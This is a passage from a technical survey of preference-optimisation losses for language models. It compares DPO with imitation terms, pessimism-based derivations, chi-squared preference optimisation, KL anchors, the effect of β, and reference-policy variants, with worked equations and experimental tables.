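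The calculations above partly support the claim about small weights. At a weight of 0.01, policy B still has a lower loss than policy A. At 0.1, A has a lower loss than B, but not lower than every policy like B. For example, a policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.04 and the rejected response a probability of one in ten billion has a combined loss of 0.47, compared with A's 0.68. A has a lower loss than every policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.04 only when the weight is above 0.22.

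For a single pair, the combined loss is lowest when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. This optimum is the same for any positive weight on the imitation loss, whether 0.01 or 10, so even a small weight removes DPO's tie between good and bad optima. With a small weight, however, progress towards the optimum can be slow, and the chosen response may lose probability along the way. In a real dataset, the weight does affect the final policy, because prompts interact through shared parameters and training stops early.

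Whether imitation dominates depends on how its term is scaled. Cho and colleagues calculate that, at $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, imitation contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the chosen response's coefficient when the term uses the whole log-probability. If the term is divided by length, the DPO part for a 200-token response is ten times as large as the imitation part at the start, and the two become equal at a margin of about 29. With this scaling, imitation dominates only on pairs the policy has already learned to separate, so stopping training earlier would reduce the problem.

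To test drift directly, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of the UltraFeedback preference dataset, at a learning rate 50 to 100 times that of their ordinary runs. They tested DPO, DPO-Positive, the combined loss and their own method, Bounded-DPO.

| Method | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|
| DPO | 372 |
| DPO plus imitation, weight 1 | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 |
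| Bounded-DPO | 177 |

The combined loss moved the policy far from its reference. It pushed the probabilities of the chosen responses towards 100%, and when asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the model produced a long string of meaningless fractions. But DPO without imitation drifted slightly further and kept repeating the same equation. The experiment therefore shows that imitation at this weight does not prevent severe overfitting, but it does not show that imitation caused it. Cho and colleagues trained the language model at only one weight, with one run per method, so testing whether imitation contributed would require runs at several weights and with imitation alone. In their ordinary runs with the same model, which lasted no more than three epochs, the combined loss scored slightly above DPO on following instructions and slightly below it on maths.

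Bounded-DPO limits the benefit of suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, it replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with the mixture

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, this quantity cannot fall below half the rejected response's reference probability. Lowering the rejected response's probability further soon does little to reduce the loss, which can keep falling only if the chosen response gains probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response then keeps at least half its reference probability as long as each step lowers the loss. An imitation weight of 1 on the whole log-probability guarantees the same minimum. Cho and colleagues also prove that the optimum of Bounded-DPO gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected one 0, as does the optimum of the combined loss. The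 smaller drift must therefore come from the path training takes. Bounded-DPO's push on a long chosen response fades as that response gains probability, whereas the imitation term keeps its full weight until the policy has almost memorised the response.

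## The argument that imitation guards against untested rewards

Liu and colleagues derive the imitation term from a principle called pessimism, so the case for it is theoretical as well as experimental. Under pessimism, a learner chooses the policy that performs best in the worst case consistent with its data. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains on a fixed dataset and cannot test new actions.

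Suppose one action has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 trials and another has averaged 1.0 over two. A learner that trusts averages picks the second, whose score may be luck. A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, say $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials, so it compares 0.67 with 0.29 and picks the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a learner that trusts averages needs good data on every action, a requirement called all-policy coverage, because one overrated action can mislead it. A pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that it can compete with any policy the data cover well, even if the data are poor elsewhere.

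Early pessimistic methods for preference data had guarantees of this kind, but *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls the methods impossible to implement. They required constructing a confidence set of plausible reward functions and then optimising for the worst case over that set. Liu and colleagues' derivation replaces both steps with one extra term in the DPO loss.

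### From a worst-case reward to an imitation loss

The starting point is a maximum over policies of a minimum over a class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

The last term is the Bradley–Terry loss of $r$ on the $N$ recorded pairs, which is low when $r$ fits the choices well. The inner minimisation selects the reward function that scores the policy lowest without fitting the pairs too badly. Contradicting the data raises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$, so the minimisation mostly lowers rewards that the data barely constrain. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of this pessimism.

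The formula subtracts the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because preference pairs provide information only about differences in reward. Without the subtraction, the minimisation could lower every reward by the same amount without worsening the fit or changing how the responses rank.

Now swap the maximum and the minimum, assuming for the moment that the order makes no difference. For each reward function, the inner problem becomes the RLHF objective. Its best policy is $\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z_r(x)$, and its best value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

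$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

The final step is the substitution that produced DPO. Writing the reward in terms of its own best policy gives

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')=-\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on $r$, so it drops out. The same substitution turns $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ into the DPO loss, and the problem becomes

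$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

This is DPO plus imitation of the baseline. The imitation arises because lowering the rewards of other responses relative to those of the baseline's responses has the same effect as making the baseline's responses more probable.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) develops a parallel method that can be made pessimistic or optimistic by changing a sign. Optimism suits a learner that can collect new comparisons, because trying untested responses is then useful. Switching from pessimism to optimism in the derivation above reverses the sign of the imitation term, so training pushes the policy away from the baseline's responses.

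### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that solves the original problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its shortfall against a competitor policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

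The bound on the shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The factor $\iota$ grows slowly with the richness of the reward class. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the class contains the true reward, and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$.

The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ measures how well the pairs test the competitor. Write $e_r(y,y')$ for the error that a reward function $r$ makes about the difference in reward between two responses. Then, with the convention that $C_\pi$ is never negative,

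$$C_\pi=\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}$$

Suppose the competitor always gives one response, the baseline always gives another, and 1% of the pairs compare the two. An error of 1 on that comparison adds at least 0.01 to the mean squared error on the data, so $C_\pi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$. If nothing in the data constrains the comparison, $C_\pi$ can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for that competitor.

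In the proof, a reward function with a typical error of $\Delta$ on the data can distort the learner's estimate of the competitor by at most $C_\pi\Delta$, but its fit worsens in proportion to $\Delta^2$. When $\Delta$ is large, the worse fit outweighs the distortion, which limits the harm a wrong reward function can do.

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is 14 at $R=1$ and about 22,000 at $R=5$. It arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. A response with a reward lead of 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, so distinguishing the two leads takes many judgements. The factor is larger than the proof needs, but using the curve's exact slope at $R$ would only reduce it to roughly $e^R+2$, or 150 at $R=5$, which still grows exponentially. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) regard exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model in *Correcting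 the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

With $R=1$, $C_\pi=2$, a modest $\iota=10$ and 60,000 pairs, the bound is at least 1.7, although no shortfall can exceed 1. The theorem describes how the shortfall scales with data and coverage, but is too loose to predict its size.

A corollary extends the guarantee to new prompts. If no prompt is more than three times as common in use as in training, the bound grows at most threefold. Liu and colleagues checked this condition by plotting numerical representations of their training and test prompts, and the two sets overlapped. The plots showed only two of 1,536 dimensions, so they are weak evidence that the condition holds.

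### What the practical loss inherits

The baseline does not have to be good, because the bound depends only on how well the data cover comparisons between the competitor and the baseline. A poor baseline does little harm in theory because the theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the imitation part of the gradient shrinks relative to the DPO part as the dataset grows.

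In practice, developers keep the weight fixed. Liu and colleagues used $\eta=0.005$ for datasets of about 60,000 and 7,000 prompts, although under the theory the weight should be roughly three times as large for the smaller one. With a fixed weight, a poor baseline keeps influencing the policy however many pairs there are. The theorem also gives no protection in the earlier example where imitating a mediocre response ruled out a better one. No pair contained the better response, so the data did not cover any competitor that used it.

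Other versions of the combined loss are further from the derivation. Dividing the imitation term by length, as Pang and colleagues do, amounts to using a baseline that favours shorter responses and an $\eta$ that varies between prompts. The closed-form step usually fails for driving planners, because a planner that outputs the mean of a fixed-width Gaussian can represent $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ only if the reward is linear in the path. Squared-error imitation may still work for such planners, but this theorem does not explain why.

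### When the swap fails

Swapping the maximum and minimum is valid if the reward class is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). Liu and colleagues need slightly less than convexity. For any two reward functions in the class, some member must give an objective value no higher than the average of their two values, whatever the policy. The KL term then makes the best policy for each reward function unique, so the swapped problem has the same solution as the original, as well as the same value.

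A small example shows why the class needs to contain averages of its reward functions. Suppose a safe response has a reward of 0.5, two other responses, $u$ and $v$, appear in no preference pair, and there is no KL term. The class has two reward functions, one that gives $u$ a reward of 1 and $v$ a reward of 0, and one that does the reverse. Both fit the data equally well. In the original order, always giving the safe response is optimal because it guarantees 0.5. In the swapped order, the reward function is chosen first and the policy is then chosen to maximise it, so the resulting policy always gives $u$ or always gives $v$. One of these responses has a true reward of 0. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, which gives all three responses a reward of 0.5, the swapped problem would select that average and its value would fall to 0.5, as in the original order.

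Huang and colleagues turn this example into a proof that DPO plus imitation can fail. Their reference policy gives the safe response half the time and each of the two untested ones with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With probability at least 6%, neither untested response appears in the data. The two candidate policies then have the same DPO loss and the same imitation loss, so no imitation weight can distinguish between them. When $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, the shortfall against the safe policy stays above a fixed amount however large $n$ becomes. A larger $\beta$ discourages the untested responses but also limits how much the policy learns. A second prompt in the full example shows that the shortfall then shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of pairs, whereas halving a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound requires only four times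 as many.

Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition, because representing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network. The guarantee, as proved, therefore does not cover language models. But the counterexample is equally far from practice, since its class contains only two policies and the proof breaks the tie between them in the worst way. A large network can approximate many averages that a two-policy class excludes. Neither group measures how far real reward classes depart from the condition, so we do not yet know whether imitation acts as pessimism in a language model.

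### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak to express uncertainty. If the reference policy gives a response once in 1,000 samples, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 6.9. For a response given once in a million samples, the divergence only doubles to 13.8, although the data contain a thousand times fewer examples of it. Their alternative penalises

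$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This quantity equals the chi-squared divergence up to scaling and a constant. It is 1,000 for the first response and a million for the second. It also bounds how much a reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves away from the data, so the penalty rises with the uncertainty.

The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. If $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a response, DPO compares $\log\rho$ for the chosen and rejected responses, while χPO compares

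$$\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

and clips the difference to a fixed range. The logarithm stays because the substitution of policy for reward works only if the best policy gives every response some probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under χPO can make a response at most 11 times as likely as under the reference policy. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000.

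The difference is visible in the one-prompt version of their example. Take $n=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that training picks the wrong reward function.

| Policy | Probability of the bad untested response | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 0.30 |
| Best under KL penalty | 94% | 0.03 |
| Best under χPO's penalty | 26% | 0.36 |
| Always the safe response | 0% | 0.50 |

Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 brings the KL policy back to 0.33, so careful tuning removes most of the damage at this size. The advantage of χPO grows with $n$.

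The theorem for χPO has no convexity condition. With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall against a competitor $\pi$ is at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V$ bounds the reward differences that those policies imply. The class must contain the best policy under the new penalty, and training must find the minimum of the loss. Both responses in every pair must also come from the reference policy. The guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model too. Huang and colleagues prove that without it no algorithm can achieve single-policy guarantees in general.

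The χPO loss still produces some bad rankings. At $\beta=0.1$, policies A, B and C from the earlier comparison have χPO losses of 0.612, 0.485 and 0.417. The loss now ranks C above the collapsed policy B, which DPO cannot do, but it still ranks B above A. The theorem relies on broad sampling from the reference policy to expose policies like B, so it gives little assurance when each prompt has a single pair.

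In tests on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO had similar win rates after one pass through the data at $\beta=0.05$ (56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO). After four passes, the rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. At $\beta=0.005$, also after four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. Huang and colleagues did not test DPO plus imitation, so their case against it is theoretical.

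### Theory from 2026

Changing the divergence does not by itself prevent displacement. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that a DPO-style loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty counts only the responses in the data. For ordinary DPO, if an unseen response has the highest estimated reward, every solution of that second problem cuts the judged responses to at most 37% of their reference probability. This limit comes from KL's generating function, $t\log t$, which has its minimum at a ratio of 0.37. Pipano and colleagues propose choosing a divergence whose generating function has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more.

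However, this criterion depends on how one writes the divergence. Adding $1-t$ to $t\log t$ moves the minimum to $t=1$ without changing the KL divergence or the DPO loss. Meeting the criterion therefore does not show that a loss is safe, although the loss that Pipano and colleagues built with it did reduce displacement in their experiments.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that the earlier guarantees require either knowing the distribution that produced the responses or having a baseline that this distribution covers well. Developers often train small models on responses from larger proprietary models, whose probabilities they cannot see. The objection is stronger against χPO than against imitating chosen responses, because imitation needs only samples of those responses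 and the data cover them automatically.

Barla and colleagues' own method trains several policies on separate parts of the data, puts their probabilities on a common scale, and weights each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. Ignoring the scale correction, the lowest values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Dividing by their total gives 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02, so the third response nearly disappears because only one policy gave it a substantial probability. Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for finite sets of prompts and responses, and report gains over DPO in models of up to 34 billion parameters. The method requires several trained adapters, and sampling slows down when the policies' probabilities differ.

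*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) builds its pessimism from conformal sets, which are ranges of plausible reward differences calibrated to contain the true difference with a chosen frequency. Its upper bound separates the error due to these ranges from the errors due to a limited policy class and a finite training sample. A matching worst-case analysis shows that the bias from the ranges can persist however many unlabelled examples the method uses. Pessimism can keep a policy away from untested responses without identifying which of them are good.

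New comparisons can test rewards that the original data left untested. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in rounds, where each new policy generates the next responses to be judged. To estimate the policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$, training on a fixed dataset requires an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of pairs. Training in rounds replaces this with a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the number of rounds. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, these factors are 10,000 and about 5. The advantage depends on the first policy covering good responses well enough for later rounds to improve on it, and on someone being available to judge each new batch.

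## KL anchors to a reference policy

A KL anchor penalises a policy for diverging from a reference policy, usually its own starting point. Developers can use one to keep the policy close to one whose behaviour they know, even when nobody is available to judge new responses. Imitating an expert can improve the policy beyond its starting point, but an anchor only pulls it back towards the reference, whether training has made it better or worse.

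KL anchors and imitation losses also act at different times. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. The anchor therefore has no effect on the first step, and its penalty then grows roughly with the square of the policy's drift from the reference. An imitation loss pushes the policy toward the expert from the first step until the two match.

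If a planner outputs the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the KL divergence between two such curves, in either direction, is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. An anchor therefore amounts to squared-error imitation of the original planner's path instead of the human's. With a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, a jump from 4 to 46.6 metres per second has a KL divergence of 907, so even a weak anchor would oppose it. However, dividing by the variance can cause problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports unstable training when the variance of the reference policy was too small.

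### Four kinds of anchor

Anchors differ mainly in whose responses they use.

| Anchor | Source of responses | What it penalises | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | The current policy | Responses the reference policy rarely gives | Much of the loss of responses the reference policy gives |
| DPO's implicit anchor | Stored pairs | Nothing directly, but the push on a pair fades as its margin grows | A shared fall in both probabilities, and shifts among unjudged responses |
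| KL term added to DPO | The current policy, or stored text | Divergence on those responses | With stored text, changes after any other text |
| Forward KL | The reference policy or an expert | Low probability on the sampled responses | Bad new responses that take little probability from the sampled ones |

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each response sampled from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy gives 10% of the time and the reference policy gives once in a billion loses 1.8 from its reward. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish, which is sampled and penalised as soon as it becomes common. A good response that the policy has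 stopped giving is never sampled, so its disappearance affects the penalty only by raising the probabilities of other responses.

A policy can also collapse in the last few tokens of a long response while its average KL divergence per token stays small. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Under this reward, a KL penalty summed over tokens favours changing only the final answer, because changing the reasoning as well adds far more to the penalty. Suppose a 500-token solution ends in an answer that the reference policy gives 20% of the time. Always giving that answer adds $\log 5 = 1.6$ to the KL divergence, an average of only 0.003 per token, whereas a divergence of 0.05 on every token would add 25.

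DPO generates no responses, so its implicit anchor covers only the stored pairs.

Adding an explicit KL term to the DPO loss fills this gap if the term is estimated on fresh responses, but generating them uses up some of the compute that DPO saves. The table applies the idea to the earlier policies A, B and C, treating all unjudged responses as one outcome. A doubles the probability of the chosen response, B has collapsed, and C gives the chosen response 80% of the time and almost never gives the rejected one.

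| Policy | DPO loss | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.659 | 0.394 | 0.527 |
| B | 0.489 | 0.533 | 1.286 |
| C | 0.489 | 0.363 | 0.577 |

With any positive weight on either KL term, C ranks above B. But B ranks below the untrained reference policy only when the weight exceeds 0.38 for reverse KL or 0.16 for forward KL. At those weights A also ranks below the reference policy, although it is an improvement. C stays above the reference policy up to a weight of 0.56 for reverse KL and 0.35 for forward KL, so the useful range is narrow. An imitation term on the chosen response would rank A above the reference policy at every weight, because A gives that response more often.

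A version that needs less computation uses the stored responses. After each token in a response, the program can compare the two policies' full next-token distributions without generating anything. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists a related method, TDPO, which subtracts a token-level KL term from the margin inside DPO's sigmoid. Such a term can detect probability moving to unjudged next tokens, but only after text in a stored response. In TDPO, the term's gradient also shrinks with the rest of the gradient as the pair becomes well separated.

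Forward KL needs samples from the reference policy. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it with a fixed dataset, which requires no new sampling because the reference policy generated the data. Minimising this penalty is the same as imitating the reference policy's responses. However, it penalises bad new behaviour only weakly. Suppose the policy moves 5% of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a million, and scales everything else down in proportion. The forward KL is only 0.05, while the reverse KL is 0.49. If an expert's responses replace the reference policy's, minimising the same formula imitates the expert and no longer protects the starting policy's other behaviour.

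### Keeping or dropping a mode

A mode is a cluster of similar behaviours, such as passing an obstacle on the left. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive exact KL formulas for policies with two modes that do not overlap. Let the reference policy give one mode a probability of $p$ and the trained policy give it $q$. If behaviour within each mode stays the same, then

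$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose the reference policy passes an obstacle on the right 30% of the time and on the left otherwise.

| Passes on the right after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.46 |
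| 0.03% | 0.35 | 1.82 |
| 0% | 0.36 | Infinite |

Suppose the reference policy gives a mode probability $p$, and the trained policy shifts that probability to other outputs in proportion to their reference probabilities. The reverse KL penalty is then at most $-\log(1-p)$, even if the policy drops the mode entirely, so it barely increases once the policy has mostly abandoned the mode. The forward KL penalty keeps growing, by about $p\log 10$ for each further tenfold fall in the mode's probability, which is about 0.69 when $p = 0.3$.

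But forward KL protects only the modes that appear in its samples. If every sample comes from a new task, the loss is $\log\frac{1}{1-q}$ plus terms that don't depend on $q$, where $q$ is now the probability of the old behaviour. Minimising this loss drives $q$ to 0, even if the policy had learned the old behaviour perfectly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a given share of the samples is old, the best policy keeps that share of old behaviour. Imitating an expert therefore doesn't directly protect skills missing from the demonstrations, but anchoring to a policy that has those skills does.

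In training, the penalty also competes with a reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the policies that are optimal under each penalty. Reverse KL gives the exponential formula behind DPO. Forward KL gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Give passing on the left a reward of 1 and passing on the right a reward of 0.9. The share of passes on the right is then as follows.

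| $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 2.8% |
| 0.001 | Practically 0 | 0.3% |

Forward KL keeps some probability on the weaker mode, but as $\beta$ decreases, this share soon falls in proportion to it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves in general that if the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least $\Delta$, the others together get at most $\beta/\Delta$ times their reference probability. In the example, this limit is 3% at $\beta = 0.01$.

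GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that penalty strength and reward sizes matter more for keeping modes than the direction of the KL divergence. When two responses have equal rewards, a KL penalty in either direction preserves the reference policy's ratio between them at any penalty strength $\beta$. To keep all good responses, they adjust the reward of each response above a quality threshold for its reference probability, so that the optimal policy produces all of these responses equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the reward objective, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not change.

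Measurements on a real model fit the two-mode example. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model until its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, was about to fall. They then continued training from this best checkpoint, with a reverse KL penalty towards it. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. Raising the weight reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less, which suggests that the policy was still dropping solutions that the reference policy used.

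Studies disagree about which direction of KL works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reverse KL worked better for a small model learning mathematics, probably because forward KL kept its output too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL much better, but its reference was the current policy, roughly adjusted to protect unusual tokens. Reverse KL made the policy match that imperfect reference closely, while forward KL only penalised it for discarding tokens. Which direction works better may therefore depend on how good the reference is.

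### What β controls in DPO

Changing $\beta$, which developers often treat as the strength of DPO's anchor, rescales the gradient step for a single pair without changing its direction. This is because $\beta$ appears only in the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, which multiplies $g_w - g_l$, the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. If a small step makes the chosen response less likely at one value of $\beta$, it does so at every value.

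$\beta$ also changes how much each pair in a batch counts. For a pair with a margin of 0 and another with a margin of 20, the weights are 0.50 and 0.45 at $\beta = 0.01$, but 0.50 and 0.12 at $\beta = 0.1$. The larger $\beta$ therefore concentrates training on the pair that the policy has not yet separated.

Kruzhilov argues that $\beta$ has two effects that developers confuse. It sets how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows, and it acts as a learning rate. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of $\beta$. The final KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.54 per token at $\beta = 0.01$, rose to 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, and was close to zero at the smallest setting, 0.0005. That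 drop contradicts the usual account, in which a smaller $\beta$ weakens the anchor and allows more drift.

A simple model explains the peak. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient with respect to the margin falls below a threshold $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

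When $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the gradient is too small for training to start. The margin is largest at $\beta \approx 4.6\tau$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further. Kruzhilov estimates $\tau$ at about 0.0006 in this experiment. By the formula, training then doesn't start below $\beta = 0.0012$, the margin peaks near $\beta = 0.0028$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about a ninth of its peak.

Two DPO runs can have almost the same loss curve but drift from the reference policy by different amounts. The DPO loss depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the margin, so halving $\beta$ and doubling the learning rate can produce almost the same curve with margins twice as large. Two such runs on the UltraFeedback dataset had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, differed by about 14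 percentage points. For a similar pair on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 10.

Kruzhilov's remedy divides the loss by $\beta$ and subtracts a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta m_\theta}}{2}$$

Dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ keeps the same optimum but removes the extra factor of $\beta$ from the gradient. This makes runs easier to compare but does not improve them. In eight paired runs, benchmark scores did not differ significantly from those of DPO with a matched learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale each step, which hides much of the effect except at very small $\beta$. The analysis still shows that developers have to measure drift, because they cannot infer it from $\beta$ or the loss. In a combined loss, dividing only the DPO part by $\beta = 0.1$ would make that part ten times as large, so the imitation weight would also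 have to be multiplied by ten to keep the same balance.

### References that rank a pair wrongly

DPO trains the policy to favour the chosen response more than the reference policy does. This is a poor standard for pairs where the reference policy favours the rejected response, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues call pessimistic pairs. Suppose the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected is −3 under the reference policy and −1 under the policy in training. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one, but the margin is already $-1 - (-3) = 2$. At $\beta = 1$ the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so training on the pair slows sharply before the ranking is right. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

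Their method, HyPO, treats a negative reference gap as zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight rises to 0.73. At $\beta = 0.01$, the change matters only when gaps are large. The same gaps would give weights of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under HyPO, while a reference gap of −100 and a policy gap of −10 would give 0.29 under DPO and 0.52 under HyPO.

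A better reference policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and the best, which had already gone through preference training, still ranked the rejected response higher in about 45% of pairs. When trained from the same starting model, the HyPO policy ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO's.

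The full method also uses a stronger reference policy and adds an extra margin. On Llama models, its AlpacaEval win rates were on average 8.9 points higher than DPO's, or 4.7 points higher without these two additions. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify labelling errors, because the label is sometimes wrong when the reference policy disagrees with it. HyPO also keeps the direction $g_w - g_l$ for each pair, so it can enlarge the update on a misranked pair but does not remove the cause of displacement.

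### Moving references

A reference policy can also become outdated. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long reasoning runs the KL term came to dominate the loss, and updates shrank. It therefore periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy and restarts the optimiser. In the ARMOR experiments, which combined an anchor with other changes, replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps worked better than never replacing it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids sudden replacements by using a moving average of past policies as the reference.

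Trust-Region DPO trains on preference pairs and updates the reference policy during training. In Yuan, Yu and colleagues' comparison, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points after correction for response length.

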